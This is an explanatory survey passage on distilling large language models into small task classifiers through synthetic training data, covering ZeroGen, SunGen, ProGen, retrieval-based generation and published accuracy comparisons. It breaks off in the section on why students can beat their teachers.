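# Training small task models on text written by large language models: how much capability transfers, and who can control its use

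## What it means to train a small model on a large model's text

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues or answers the text a user gives it. Most people use such a model directly, but it can also write or label examples of a task. Someone can then train a much smaller model on those examples to do the task alone.

Suppose a travel company wants to sort its customers' chat messages. "Can I change my flight?" should go to the booking software, a complaint to a person, and a question about luggage to a help page. The company can describe each category in a sentence or two, but nobody has labeled real messages by category. It could send every incoming message to a large model, along with the list of categories, and pay for each reply for as long as the service runs. Or it could ask the large model once to write thousands of messages of each kind,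 then use them to train a small classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes.

*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Amsterdam and the travel site Booking.com, describes several reasons a company might have no labelled messages. The product may not have launched yet, customers' needs may have changed faster than annotators can keep up, or the company may be entering a new market. For example, an American travel platform that opens a trip planner in India has no Indian trip-planning conversations to train on. The researchers had a large model write whole conversations from only the definitions of the categories, then trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and distilroberta-base, to recognise what the customer wanted at each turn.

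Other projects start with a little real data. *Does online sustainability communication shape public discourse?* (2026) studied online exchanges between Dutch tenants and housing providers. The researchers held back 262 of their labelled comments for testing and gave the other 246 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples for generating 13,000 new ones. They trained three Dutch-language models on the new comments and used the resulting classifier to sort the study's full collection of roughly 3,200.

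### The basic terms

The large model whose output supplies the training data is the *teacher*, and the smaller model trained on that output is the *student*. A student built for one job, such as sorting reviews or recognising a caller's intent, is a *task model*. Developers also train general chat assistants as students. Training examples that a model, rather than a person, wrote or labelled are *synthetic data*.

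Most students start from a *base model*, a general model already trained on ordinary text in a stage called pretraining. The student's builder then trains it further on the synthetic data. Teachers have base models too, since developers train a raw text predictor further before offering it to the public.

*Prompting* means having the teacher do the task itself by putting each input into a written instruction. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example for film reviews. A program adds the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the movie review is" to each review and compares the probabilities that the teacher assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This requires no training, but the entire teacher has to run for every review.

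*Zero-shot* means without human-labelled examples of the task. A prompt is zero-shot when it contains no solved examples. In *zero-shot dataset generation*, the teacher writes a whole labelled dataset from a task description alone. The travel company's plan is an example, but the Dutch study's procedure is not, because its researchers showed the teacher real comments. Real examples used to guide the teacher are called *seed examples*.

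A *domain* is a kind of text with its own subjects and wording, such as film reviews or tweets. *Domain shift* is the difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on. Training on synthetic data makes some shift likely, since a customer in a hurry does not write the way a large language model does by default. To account for this, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues instructed their teacher model to imitate users who type curt commands, slang or bare keywords.

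### Three procedures called distillation

Training a student model on a teacher model is commonly called distillation. People use the term for at least three procedures, and each needs the teacher to provide something different.

The oldest approach is to train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, trace distillation to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues, who compressed large classifiers into small ones, and its form for neural networks to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Such a classifier computes a score for every class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to reproduce the full set of probabilities, called a *soft label*, reasoning that the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. Given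 a picture of a BMW, the teacher may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot". Such ratios show how the teacher generalises, and the label "BMW" alone leaves them out.

In its simplest form, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

$$L=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

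where *v* stands for the teacher's scores, *z* for the student's, and *i* runs over the classes. The loss *L* is lowest when the student's probabilities *q* equal the teacher's probabilities *p*. The temperature *T* is a number that flattens both sets. Suppose a customer writes "I'd rather fly on Tuesday, what would that cost?" and the teacher gives 0.70 to changing a booking, 0.28 to a price question and 0.02 to a complaint. At *T* = 2 the same scores yield about 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09, so the less likely classes count for more in the sum. Once training is over, the student runs at the normal temperature of 1.

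The messages in this procedure need no human labels, because the teacher's probabilities take their place. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second term to the loss that rewards the student for predicting them, usually with a much lower weight. The method also applies to models that write text. At each position in a text, such a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The tokens are then the classes, and the loss is the sum over all positions.

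*Labelling existing text* asks less of the teacher. The developer collects real inputs, the teacher answers each one, and the student trains on the pairs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, write the two steps as

$$x\sim\mathcal{X},\qquad y\sim p_T(y\mid I\oplus x)$$

Labelling takes an input *x* from an existing collection, attaches it to an instruction *I*, and records the teacher's answer *y*. (The subscript *T* stands for the teacher, not temperature.) The answer may be just the name of a class, or it may be longer and include a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Labelling keeps the inputs realistic if the collection resembles the inputs the student will receive later. However, it requires an existing collection, whose size and variety limit the training data. Where the inputs are private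 conversations, sending them to an outside company is also a problem.

In *generating the text itself*, the teacher also writes the inputs. Xu and colleagues distinguish between expansion, where the teacher sees seed examples and writes more like them, and data curation, where it gets only a topic, a label or other information about the text it should write. The Dutch comments are a case of expansion, and the travel company would be doing data curation. Ye and colleagues also use data curation. They pick the label first and then have the teacher write a text to fit it, so the label is right only if the teacher followed the instruction. They regard their method as an unusual variant of distillation, since only machine-written text passes from teacher to student. The student can therefore have any architecture.

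Labelling and generation are closer to Hinton's method than they may look. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that when a developer sees only the teacher's text, the soft label becomes a 1 for the token the teacher produced and a 0 for every other token. The loss above then reduces to the ordinary one for training on fixed answers. For the customer who wants to fly on Tuesday, the student would receive "changing a booking" and no sign that a price question was a serious alternative. A developer could recover some of the lost information by asking for the label a hundred times. If the teacher samples its answers in proportion to its probabilities, the tally should come out near 70, 28 and 2, but this would take a hundred calls for one message.

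In current debate, "distillation" mostly has its looser meaning of any use of a stronger model's outputs to train a weaker one. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects' commentary on Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese developers, notes this usage and suggests that "synthetic data" would describe the practice better.

### What access each procedure needs

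To train a student that writes text to match a teacher's probabilities, the usual methods need those probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adds that the teacher and student must share that vocabulary. Some methods also match the two networks' internal activations, the intermediate numbers each network computes on the way to its output. A developer can use all of these methods if they own the teacher or if it is an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers call this white-box access. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, and Swift and Psounis describe it as the only option when the teacher is proprietary.

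Companies sell access to proprietary models mainly through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends and receives text. Interconnects states that probability matching is impossible with such models because the interface does not expose the right information. However, *Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's developer reference, says that a customer can request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support for the options on that page varies by model. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude, but this interface ignores requests for probabilities and returns none.

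Twenty tokens out of a whole vocabulary are a poor basis for training a general-purpose student by Hinton's method. But if a task model only has to choose among five classes, and each class name is a single token, the top 20 may well include all five, giving the customer a nearly complete soft label. So Interconnects' claim seems right for general text but too strong for simple classification, at least with models that support the option.

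Labelling and generation need only an interface that accepts an instruction and returns text, which an ordinary paid account provides. A provider can stop reporting probabilities with little effect on most customers, but it has to keep returning text because that is what they pay for.

### Sizes, hardware and control

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A common format stores each parameter in two bytes, so a model in that format takes up roughly twice as many bytes of memory as it has parameters.

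| Parameters | Example | Memory for the parameters | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 7 million | the LSTM task models of Ye and colleagues | 14 megabytes | almost any computer or phone |
| 66 million | DistilBERT | 132 megabytes | a laptop or phone, without a graphics card |
| 1 to 7 billion | the usual range for students that write text, according to Swift and Psounis | 2 to 14 gigabytes | a workstation; the smallest also on a recent phone |
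| 175 billion | GPT-3 | 350 gigabytes | a server with several specialised processors |

An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, a Google model that reads text but does not write it. DistilBERT's makers trained it to match BERT's probabilities. The last column is approximate because running a model takes some memory beyond the parameters, while storing the parameters less precisely saves a good deal. The gaps between the rows would still be large after adjusting for both. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 2,650 times as many parameters as DistilBERT and 25,000 times as many as the LSTM, and today's large models also have hundreds of billions of parameters. The devices Swift and Psounis have in mind for distilled models include smartphones and single-board computers.

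The task model can be small however large its teacher is. The teacher runs only while it produces the data, so a developer can switch to a bigger teacher and keep the task model the same size, as Ye and colleagues note. The more messages the company has to sort, the more likely the savings in daily use are to outweigh the effort of making the data.

*Deployment control* is the power of a developer or government to decide who can use a capability, for what purpose and with which safeguards. As long as the travel company sends each message to the large model, the model's provider can refuse a request, change the safeguards or close the account. The trained student is a file that its owner can copy and run offline, so the provider cannot apply these measures to whatever part of the teacher's capability the student has learned.

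## How the training examples are generated and cleaned

Many methods for generating a task dataset build on ZeroGen (Ye et al., 2022), which needs no labelled examples. It did well on film reviews but badly on questions about a passage. Later researchers kept its basic loop but changed what goes into the prompt, which examples the student trains on, or both.

### The ZeroGen procedure

For film reviews, a program first picks a label at random, giving every class the same chance. It then puts the label into a prompt and has the teacher continue the text:

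$$y\sim \mathrm{U}(y_1,\dots,y_k),\qquad x\sim P(\cdot\mid T(y))$$

*U* is the uniform distribution over the *k* classes, *T*(*y*) is the prompt containing the label *y*, and *P* is the teacher's probability distribution over continuations. For a positive review, the prompt is "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark. The teacher generates text until it produces a closing quotation mark. If the result is "A deep and meaningful movie", the program stores that text with the label "positive" and draws the next label.

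Ye and colleagues generated 200,000 examples per task this way. They held back about a tenth as a validation set, which a developer uses to decide which version of the student to keep. Validation sets normally contain real data, but a zero-shot project has none, so some faults are hard to notice. If the teacher never writes a certain kind of review, the validation set lacks that kind too, and the student's score will not reflect the gap.

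Some tasks need two texts that stand in a certain relation. In natural language inference, for example, the student has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. ZeroGen handles such tasks in two steps. It takes the first text, *c*, from an unlabelled collection, and the teacher writes only the second:

$$c\sim\mathcal{C},\qquad x\sim P(\cdot\mid T(c,y))$$

Question answering has no fixed list of labels, so ZeroGen uses a standard language-processing program to find the names and similar items in a passage. It picks one of them at random as the answer, and the teacher writes a question to fit.

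### What it achieved in 2022

The main teacher was GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The table compares the accuracy of DistilBERT, the 66-million-parameter student, with the accuracy from prompting the teacher directly.

| Task | Prompting GPT2-XL | Student, synthetic data | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 80.64 | 84.28 | 87.24 |
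| SST-2 (the same for single sentences) | 89.22 | 87.27 | 89.68 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 60.60 | 71.19 | 88.05 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 57.04 | 59.93 | 58.12 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 4.61 | 25.50 | 76.28 |

The SQuAD row shows how many answers match the human answer exactly. Guessing would score about 50% on the other four tasks, so the RTE results are all poor, and the student's small advantage over human labels on RTE means little. RTE has only 2,500 human-labelled training examples.

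Across three sizes of GPT-2 and six tasks, the DistilBERT student beat its own teacher in 15 of 18 comparisons, even though everything it learned about the task came from the teacher's text. Ye and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained for one task separates the classes better than a general text generator does. On SQuAD, the student also has the advantage of only having to mark where the answer starts and ends, while the teacher has to produce the answer word by word from its whole vocabulary. When prompted to classify IMDb reviews, the smallest GPT-2 scored 51.52%, barely better than guessing, but the reviews it wrote leaned the right way often enough to train a student to 73.24%.

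The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers changed "The movie review in positive sentiment is" to "The positive movie review is", the accuracy of prompting on IMDb fell from 80.64% to 67.60%, while the student's accuracy fell from 81.84% to 77.44%. Using a bigger teacher, the 175-billion-parameter model OPT, with the same prompts raised the student's SQuAD score to 33.27% but lowered its IMDb score to 79.99% and its QNLI score to 52.97%, so a prompt that suits one teacher may not suit another.

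### Correct labels against varied texts

The developer chooses how the teacher picks each token from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-*k* sampling draws from the *k* most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.9. Sampling from a larger set of tokens gives more varied texts, but more of them don't match the label in the prompt.

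Ye and colleagues measured both effects on IMDb. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of the other texts in the dataset. A score near 1 means the texts are nearly copies of each other. To measure correctness, they trained RoBERTa-Large, a bigger relative of BERT, on the human-labelled reviews and counted how often its predictions matched the synthetic labels.

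| How the texts were made | Labels judged correct | Self-BLEU | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.67% | 0.92 | 74.40% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 5 | 94.46% | 0.59 | 79.50% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 40 | 84.91% | 0.25 | 83.70% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 80 | 84.11% | 0.20 | 83.70% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 82.53% | 0.15 | 83.40% |
| People | 92.42% | 0.30 | 87.2% |

In a dataset of 200,000 reviews, moving from greedy decoding to *k* = 40 would raise the number of wrong labels from under 1,000 to about 30,000. The student still gained more than nine points, because it learns little from repeated copies of the same review, even when the labels are reliable. At *k* = 40, the texts were already slightly more varied than human reviews, and looser sampling did not improve the student further.

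These correctness figures are only estimates, because RoBERTa-Large also disagreed with 8% of the human labels. Four experts who read 100 texts per method rated nucleus sampling more correct than top-*k* 40, 0.81 to 0.72, which reverses the order in the table. With so few texts, the difference could be due to chance.

Harder tasks favour more conservative sampling. A SQuAD question has to fit both a passage and an answer, and even with greedy decoding, the checking model marked only 31% of questions as correct. The figure was 19% at *k* = 5 and 13% with nucleus sampling. The best student models on both SQuAD and QNLI were trained on text generated at *k* = 5.

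Changing the sampling setting alone therefore reduces one fault but worsens the other. To reduce both, a developer has to add variety by some means other than random sampling, or find the bad examples afterwards.

### Variety from examples, attributes and documents

Seed examples are the simplest addition to the prompt. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) measured their effect on six classification tasks, including news topics, political bias and humour. The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, with 435 million parameters. When Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B wrote the training data from instructions alone, the student averaged 65.3%. With 32 real examples in each prompt, it averaged 80.1%. A student trained on human-labelled data averaged 89.4%. With Claude Instant, an early small model from Anthropic, as the teacher, adding the examples raised the average from 56.7% to 74.9%.

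Fifteen or more points is a lot, but the researchers used somewhat more labelled data than "32" suggests. They drew the examples from a pool of 50 per class, or 100 per class for tasks with two classes. The pool for the product-category task, which has 23 classes, therefore held 1,150 labelled reviews.

Another approach is to vary the instruction. The program draws attributes such as a topic, a style and a length, then writes a prompt for a text with that combination. ZeroGen did this in a small way by having the teacher invent a film title before writing a review of that film, which raised the student's score on IMDb from 81.84% to 83.40%. A later method, AttrPrompt, uses longer lists of attributes, which a person compiles with the help of GPT-3.5. The Booking.com researchers also varied the instruction by telling the model to write like a curt or slangy customer.

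However, prompts that specify attributes still rely on the teacher for facts, and it tends to repeat the same well-known ones. Divekar and Durrett measured a Self-BLEU of 71.5 for AttrPrompt's one-sentence film reviews, against 35.5 for human reviews (on a 0–100 scale, comparing sequences of up to five words). By this measure, the generated reviews were twice as repetitive, even though their teacher was much stronger than GPT-2.

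The SynthesizRR method gets its facts from real documents. It uses each seed example to search a large collection, such as 15 million product descriptions or 30 million news articles, and keeps documents that resemble the example without nearly repeating it. The teacher then rewrites each document as a text with the required label. In one case, the search returned a technical description of a laptop microphone, and Llama 2 turned it into a customer's review that praises the price and complains of distortion. Every prompt contains a different document, which gives the teacher new material each time.

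Retrieval made the generated text much more varied. A set of 8,000 human product reviews mentioned 3,943 different organisations. The same number of reviews written from 32 seed examples mentioned 480, and those written from retrieved documents mentioned 2,718. Accuracy improved much less. Compared with 32 seed examples alone, retrieval raised the student's average from 80.1% to 81.4% with Llama 2 and from 74.9% to 78.2% with Claude Instant. On two of the six tasks, the student trained on Llama 2's text did slightly worse. Retrieval helped far more when the prompt contained no examples, raising the Llama 2 average from 65.3% to 77.3%, but that comparison favours retrieval because the search still used the seed examples. A developer can therefore get much of this gain by showing the teacher real examples.

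*CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, December 2025) extended retrieval to tasks where the output is an answer or a summary. A user writes 8 or 32 examples, each with a source text, an instruction and the desired output. CRAFT searches 383 million web documents for ones similar to the user's examples, and Mistral 7B Instruct, an open-weight model, turns each document it finds into a new training example. CRAFT then deletes outputs that closely match each other or the user's examples.

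The students were general 7-billion-parameter models, no smaller than the model that wrote the data. Training on 25,000 synthetic examples instead of the 32 seed examples raised accuracy from 65.7% to 80.4% on biology questions and from 39.1% to 48.0% on medical ones. Students trained on the generated data mostly matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct. Ziegler and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain comes from the retrieved documents rather than from knowledge already in the writing model. That seems plausible, though training for a single task format probably accounts for some of the gain, as it did for ZeroGen's students.

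The exception was recipes, where the student got worse as the dataset grew. This is probably because filling a larger dataset means including search results that are less similar to the seed examples.

Developers who have a few real examples can also use them to adjust the teacher. If a label appears only in the prompt, its influence can fade over a long text, and the teacher's output drifts towards the kind of text in its pretraining data. *Generating Synthetic Datasets for Few-shot Prompt Tuning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses 16 real examples per class to train a short list of numbers that goes before the teacher's input, leaving the teacher's parameters unchanged. This method requires white-box access to the teacher.

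They then train the student on real and synthetic examples together, and here the two kinds of data can conflict. Each batch of examples produces a gradient, a vector that shows how to change the student's parameters to reduce its errors on that batch. If the synthetic gradient *g*<sub>syn</sub> points partly against the real gradient *g*<sub>real</sub>, so that their dot product is negative, the method removes the opposing part:

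$$g'_{\text{syn}}=g_{\text{syn}}-\frac{g_{\text{syn}}\cdot g_{\text{real}}}{\lVert g_{\text{real}}\rVert^{2}}\;g_{\text{real}}$$

The remaining vector is at a right angle to the real gradient. The student can still learn from the synthetic data, but to a first approximation, this can no longer undo what it learns from the real examples in that step.

### Learning which examples to trust

SunGen cleans the generated data without changing how it is generated. In *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022) noticed that a student model trained on ZeroGen's data got worse on real reviews after a few passes through the data, while its accuracy on the training data kept rising, because it was memorising mistakes. Some examples had the wrong label, such as a review labelled positive that calls its subject one of the worst cult films ever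 made. Others expressed no clear opinion.

SunGen gives each example *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and learns the weights by solving two problems, one inside the other:

$$\hat\theta(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_{\text{robust}}\big(f(x_j,\hat\theta(w)),y_j\big)$$

The first line trains the student *f*, with parameters *θ*, on *N* synthetic examples, using the ordinary loss multiplied by each example's weight. The second line tests the trained student on *M* other synthetic examples and finds weights that would have produced a better student. The program starts every weight at 0.5 and alternates between the two steps 50 times.

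The obvious difficulty is that the *M* test examples contain mistakes too. Earlier methods of this kind used a clean, human-labelled set there. SunGen instead uses a loss function that tolerates wrong labels. For any input, the losses for all possible labels must add up to the same constant *C*. Suppose that there are two classes and that chance flips a fraction *η* of the labels. If *ℓ* is the loss for the correct label, the loss for the wrong one is *C* − *ℓ*, and the expected loss is

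$$(1-\eta)\,\ell+\eta\,(C-\ell)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell+\eta\,C$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, 1 − 2*η* is positive, so the student with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the correct labels.

The ordinary loss lacks this property. It equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the stated label, so it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. If a student rightly gives a false label a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6, nearly seven times the loss at a probability of 0.5. SunGen's loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, so the loss at 0.01 is only about twice the loss at 0.5. Networks are hard to train directly with such losses, so SunGen uses its robust loss only to set the weights of the training examples.

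With GPT2-XL as teacher, SunGen raised DistilBERT's average over eight classification tasks from 83.2% to 86.0%. On IMDb, DistilBERT improved from 84.28% to 89.38%, a higher score than it achieved with human labels. Gao and colleagues reported a larger IMDb gain for the small LSTM student, from 71.52% to 84.10%, but their ZeroGen baseline may have been unusually weak, since Ye and colleagues reported 79.80% for an LSTM trained on ZeroGen data.

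Their experiment with dataset sizes does not depend on that figure. An LSTM scored 78.29% when trained on a million unselected reviews, 79.96% when trained on 20,000 reviews that the program chose using the weights, and 86.56% when trained on the full million with weights. Low weights also indicated bad labels. Among the 10,000 IMDb reviews with the lowest weights, a checking model agreed with fewer than 5% of the labels.

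SunGen's guarantee depends on two assumptions that a real teacher may break. The first is that labeling errors are random, as in the derivation above, but a teacher might consistently write sarcastic reviews under the wrong label. The second is that reweighting the synthetic texts can reproduce the real distribution. This is possible only if the teacher at least occasionally writes every kind of text that real users write, because reweighting only changes how much existing examples count.

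### Feedback from the student

The student can also influence what the teacher writes next. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ProGen*, generate data in rounds of 1,000 examples. After each round they train a student and estimate how much each example *z* helped it, using an influence function:

$$I(z)=-\nabla L'(D_{\text{val}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction in which the example moves the student's parameters, and ∇*L*′(*D*<sub>val</sub>) does the same for a synthetic validation set, again with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for the curvature of the loss. The more negative the result, the more the example improves the student on the validation set. For part of the next round, the teacher's prompt includes a few of the 50 most helpful examples.

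Over five review datasets, this raised DistilBERT's average from 82.9% to 86.5%. The result also depended much less on the prompt, with the standard deviation across prompts falling from about 5 points to under 1. On SST-2, most of the gain came from showing the teacher any examples at all. ZeroGen scored 82.77%, adding random synthetic examples to the prompt raised this to 86.81%, and choosing the examples by influence raised it to 87.20%. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the gain was smaller and nearly all of it came from the choice of examples. Real examples did best on every dataset where the researchers tested them, reaching 90.20% on SST-2. That figure is probably a little too high because the examples came from the test set, although the researchers removed generated texts that closely copied them.

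A related approach, error extrapolation, uses the student's mistakes. The developer trains a student on a first synthetic dataset, tests it on real labelled examples, and collects the ones it gets wrong. The teacher then writes new texts similar to each of these, with the correct label, and a new student trains on the enlarged dataset. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes *LLM2LLM*, which follows the same cycle.

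Unlike SunGen, this method can make up for phrases that the teacher never wrote. If real customers use such a phrase, the student will probably fail on it, and the developer can see from the failure what to ask for. The method needs a set of real labelled examples large enough to contain such failures. In the best-known tests of error extrapolation, that set was the benchmark's entire human-labelled training set. A developer who has that much labelled data could train on it directly, so those results are an upper bound for anyone starting with a few dozen examples.

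### Letting a model judge the examples

The teacher writes each text to fit a given label, so a developer can also have it classify the finished text. If the two labels differ, the example is discarded. UniGen, a method for domain shift, instead replaces the original label with the teacher's label probabilities.

Several results suggest that label agreement is a poor measure of an example's value. Gao and colleagues deleted every example for which a model's predicted confidence was low. The LSTM improved on IMDb, from 71.52% to 79.97%, but fell from 80.48% to 70.44% on Amazon product reviews and from 84.95% to 76.91% on Yelp. A model can be unsure because the label is wrong or because the text is difficult, and the filter removes both kinds of example. SunGen's weights, which improved the student on all three datasets, were higher for harder texts. On Amazon reviews, the 10,000 examples with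 the highest weights had correct labels 84% of the time, compared with 94% for ZeroGen's data in general.

Divekar and Durrett found the same pattern with newer teachers. For product categories, a model trained on human data agreed with 88% of the labels that Llama 2 produced from seed examples, but only 72% of those it produced from retrieved documents. The student trained on the dataset made from retrieved documents was still more accurate, at 72.4% against 68.6%. Texts that state their category plainly are easy to label, but the student learns little from them about borderline cases.

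To test this, they removed the 17% of examples on which the student's predictions changed least during training, which are mostly the easy ones. Students trained on retrieval data improved by about two points, while those trained on data Llama 2 generated from seed examples lost 28 points on average. Students trained on Claude Instant's data lost only about one point, so the collapse may be partly due to that particular Llama 2 dataset.

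A judge model can assess more than the label. Gao, Pei and colleagues (2025) use a framework modelled on peer review, in which some small language models write examples and others do the checking usually left to one large model. Ziegler and colleagues used a judge to find out why CRAFT failed on recipes. They had Llama 3 8B answer 500 instructions from each training set, and the larger Llama 3 70B compared these answers with the ones in the dataset. It rated the dataset's answer higher about 40% of the time in sets of 100 and 500 examples, but only about 30% of the time in the set of 25,000. Even if a judge is a poor filter for single examples, a developer can use it to check quality as the dataset grows and stop when quality drops.

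### Which fixes hold up with newer teachers

Comparing the published results directly is misleading because the researchers used different teachers and dataset sizes. Divekar and Durrett therefore took the datasets that earlier researchers had released, cut each to 6,000 examples, and trained the same DistilBERT student on each. A dash means that the original researchers did not test that task or did not release their data.

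| Method | Teacher | Yelp | AG News | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen | GPT2-XL | – | – | – | 82.4 |
| SunGen | GPT2-XL | – | – | 84.9 | – |
| AttrPrompt | GPT-3.5 | 89.3 | 79.8 | – | 80.8 |
| Error extrapolation | GPT-3.5 | – | – | 87.1 | – |
| SynthesizRR, range of four versions | Llama 2 or Claude Instant | 89.4–91.3 | 84.1–86.0 | 81.6–86.3 | 80.6–84.4 |
| Human labels | none | 94.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 88.2 |

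Retrieval clearly led only on AG News. That task involves sorting news articles by topic, so knowledge of many different events should help most there. Error extrapolation did better on IMDb. On SST-2, data from a 2019 teacher model was about as good as data from GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Some of the older methods' reputation comes from using larger datasets. SunGen's published score on IMDb was 89.4% with 200,000 examples, but it scored 4.5 points lower with the smaller dataset. No method matched the accuracy of training on 6,000 human-labelled examples on any of the four tasks.

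For easy tasks, better teachers have made wrong labels less of a problem. When Llama 2 wrote news articles from seed examples, the checking model's predictions matched 92.4% of the labels, compared with 93.8% on human data. For political bias and humour, they matched only about 71%. Weighting schemes like SunGen's should therefore have few wrong labels to remove from a topic dataset, but may still help with subtler categories. This is an inference, since SunGen's and ProGen's main experiments all used GPT2-XL.

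Repetition has been harder to fix. CRAFT compared retrieval with Self-Instruct, in which a model writes new examples modelled on a few seeds, and Evol-Instruct, in which it rewrites the seeds to make them more complex. Self-Instruct sometimes did as well as retrieval with 100 or 500 examples, but with 5,000 or 25,000, retrieval did better in every case but one. A large dataset therefore seems to need outside material, though a few seeds can be enough to start a small one. Retrieval was also less sensitive to the quality of the seeds. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced their hand-written seeds with benchmark examples or machine-written ones, CRAFT's scores varied by a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 3.5 for Evol-Instruct and 4.3 for Self-Instruct.

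Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, tested more recent open-weight teachers (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3). They often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they needed, because so many were near-copies of each other or of human examples. Even after they removed these, the synthetic data were much less useful than the same amount of human data. When rating film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, students trained on synthetic data scored between 38% and 43%, compared with 58% for those trained on human data. The best synthetic result for marking each word's part of speech was 82%, compared with 93% for human data. For working out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, the best synthetic result was 25%, compared with 93%, and some teachers could not produce data in the required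 format.

These teachers have at most 27 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better, particularly at following a format. Five grades of sentiment are also harder to tell apart than two, and the boundary between "negative" and "very negative" depends on the habits of the people who labelled the data. A teacher cannot infer those habits from a description, and two examples in the prompt may not be enough to show them.

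Lago and colleagues also compared four prompts: a bare instruction, one with two human examples, one with examples of different difficulty, and one that asked for ambiguous cases. They recorded how confident the student was about each synthetic example during training and how much that confidence changed. The more elaborate prompts had no consistent effect on either measure. These measures reflect how hard the examples are to learn, not how accurate the finished student is, so the result does not contradict the large benefit of seed examples in the earlier experiments. It does suggest that asking a teacher for difficult examples does not reliably produce them.

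Choosing among examples that had already been generated worked somewhat better. The researchers trained students on different thirds of each dataset. The third that the student most often classified correctly during training tended to give better results than either the hardest third or the third it was most confident about. If that holds more widely, the examples worth keeping are those that a student usually classifies correctly, but not with the highest confidence.

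## How accurate the small model is on the task it was made for

Comparing a student with its teacher shows what a developer loses or gains by switching to the small model. To see how much quality the developer loses by training on synthetic data, the student can be compared with the same model trained on human-labelled text. In published tests, students often beat their teachers but usually do worse than students trained on human labels.

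### Students compared with their teachers

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, used the open-weight model Llama 3 70B to write training data in 11 languages. The three main tasks were telling positive from negative texts, sorting sentences into seven topics, and identifying which of ten things a user wants from a virtual assistant (intent recognition). A fourth task, detecting sarcasm, was in English only. Llama wrote 200 examples per label, or 100 for sarcasm.

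The main student was XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual relative of BERT with about 560 million parameters. The researchers also tried three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, either training them on the synthetic examples or putting a few of the examples in the prompt. They ran every experiment 20 times because results from small training sets depend heavily on chance. The table shows the average gain over the teacher in percentage points of accuracy, leaving out sarcasm. "Low-resource" languages, such as Welsh and Telugu, have little text for training models. The high-resource languages were English and German.

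| Use of the synthetic examples | Low-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Training XLM-RoBERTa | 13 | 5–6 |
| In the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 9 |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 11 |

On average, 50 synthetic examples were enough for a student to outperform the teacher, though XLM-RoBERTa needed 100 to 150 to do so reliably in English and German.

Most of the 13-point average comes from intent recognition, where students gained up to 40 points in low-resource languages and up to 30 in high-resource ones, and some overtook the teacher with only ten examples. Topic classification improved by at most about 5 points in low- and medium-resource languages and not at all in high-resource ones. In sentiment classification, even with all 400 examples, XLM-RoBERTa only approached the teacher's accuracy in low-resource languages and ended about 5 points behind in English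 and German.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Pecher and colleagues gave the teacher model more help with writing examples than with classifying them. The writing prompt included a description of the label and ten real examples of it, so the generation was not strictly zero-shot. The classification prompt listed only the label names, such as "datetime convert" and "audio volume down".

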